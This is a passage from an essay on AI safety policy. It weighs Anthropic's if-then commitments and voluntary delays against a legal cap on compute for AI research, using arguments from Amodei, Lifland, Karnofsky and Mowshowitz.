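Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the strategy behind the measures. Amodei hopes to lead the industry in capabilities and draw competitors towards safer practices. Mowshowitz objects that this also draws them into a faster race, and that even the best practices on offer are badly inadequate. Lifland's group also wants to go much further. It would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because it expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years.

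### Thresholds or limits on computing power?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about what the law should limit. Amodei favours letting the government block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. The project prefers caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. But he thinks disputes over individual decisions are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. Anthropic's threshold for automated research illustrates the problem, since METR could not say with confidence how much progress had sped up, even with access to private data. Officials could enforce a cap on computing power without knowing the size of that speedup.

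A fixed cap removes the pressure that Karnofsky described, since a company gains nothing by denying that its model is dangerous if the limit is the same either way. But better algorithms let researchers achieve more with the same computers, so the cap would slow them less each year. It would also hold back useful research along with dangerous research unless the law made exceptions, which companies would then argue about. Someone would still have to choose the level and decide when to raise it, which requires some of the judgment the cap was meant to avoid.

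In 2023, some critics of the first if-then commitments wanted limits on computing power. Karnofsky replied in 2026 that he had seen almost no political support for capping the size of training runs. That shows caps were harder to enact, not that they would work less well. By November, however, Amodei was asking for a legal speed limit on AI research, so the political obstacle may have become smaller.

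### Caution that nobody can enforce

Defenders of if-then commitments can cite the jailbreak defences as a success. Anthropic named a safeguard in advance, people across the company worked to have it ready, and they kept maintaining it after the company dropped the promise to pause. Defenders can also argue that version 3.0 kept a good part of the method, because the Roadmap goals that worked best had a date and a test that Anthropic had chosen beforehand.

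Critics can point to the higher thresholds, the commitments that would have burdened Anthropic most. These led to little useful work, made some findings unwelcome, and were removed before they took effect. Critics can add that the company's most visible acts of caution in 2026 did not come from its list of hazards. A framework with only thresholds would have allowed Anthropic to release Mythos Preview to everyone and start pretraining in November.

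These cases give the most support to the view that use matters more than form. Anthropic's leaders held back one model and delayed another when no published rule required them to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the company's safety culture relatively strong, though still inadequate, and notes that it sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. This inconsistency is also the weakness of relying on judgment, because the people who chose to be careful in November can choose differently in March without first revising a document.

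Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and he writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This very broad promise has the form of an if-then commitment, but its trigger is what the company's leaders believe. The old policy at least named a capability that someone else could test for, even when the test was poor.

Anthropic could make some of its recent caution harder to withdraw by writing it into the policy. Checking a 14-day wait requires only the date training ended and a record of how staff used the model afterwards. The company could also set minimum staffing for its safety goals, as GovAI suggests, now that it has shown it can move 100 people. Anthropic could easily keep both promises, and neither would require proof that a model is dangerous.

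The pretraining delay will be a harder test. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said the company had decided to require a higher standard before training its next generation of models, but he gave no measure of that standard when he announced the delay. If pretraining begins on time, outsiders will know that Anthropic was satisfied. To judge whether it should have been, they will need the company to publish its reasons, or the independent evaluators now working inside it to be free to disagree in public.
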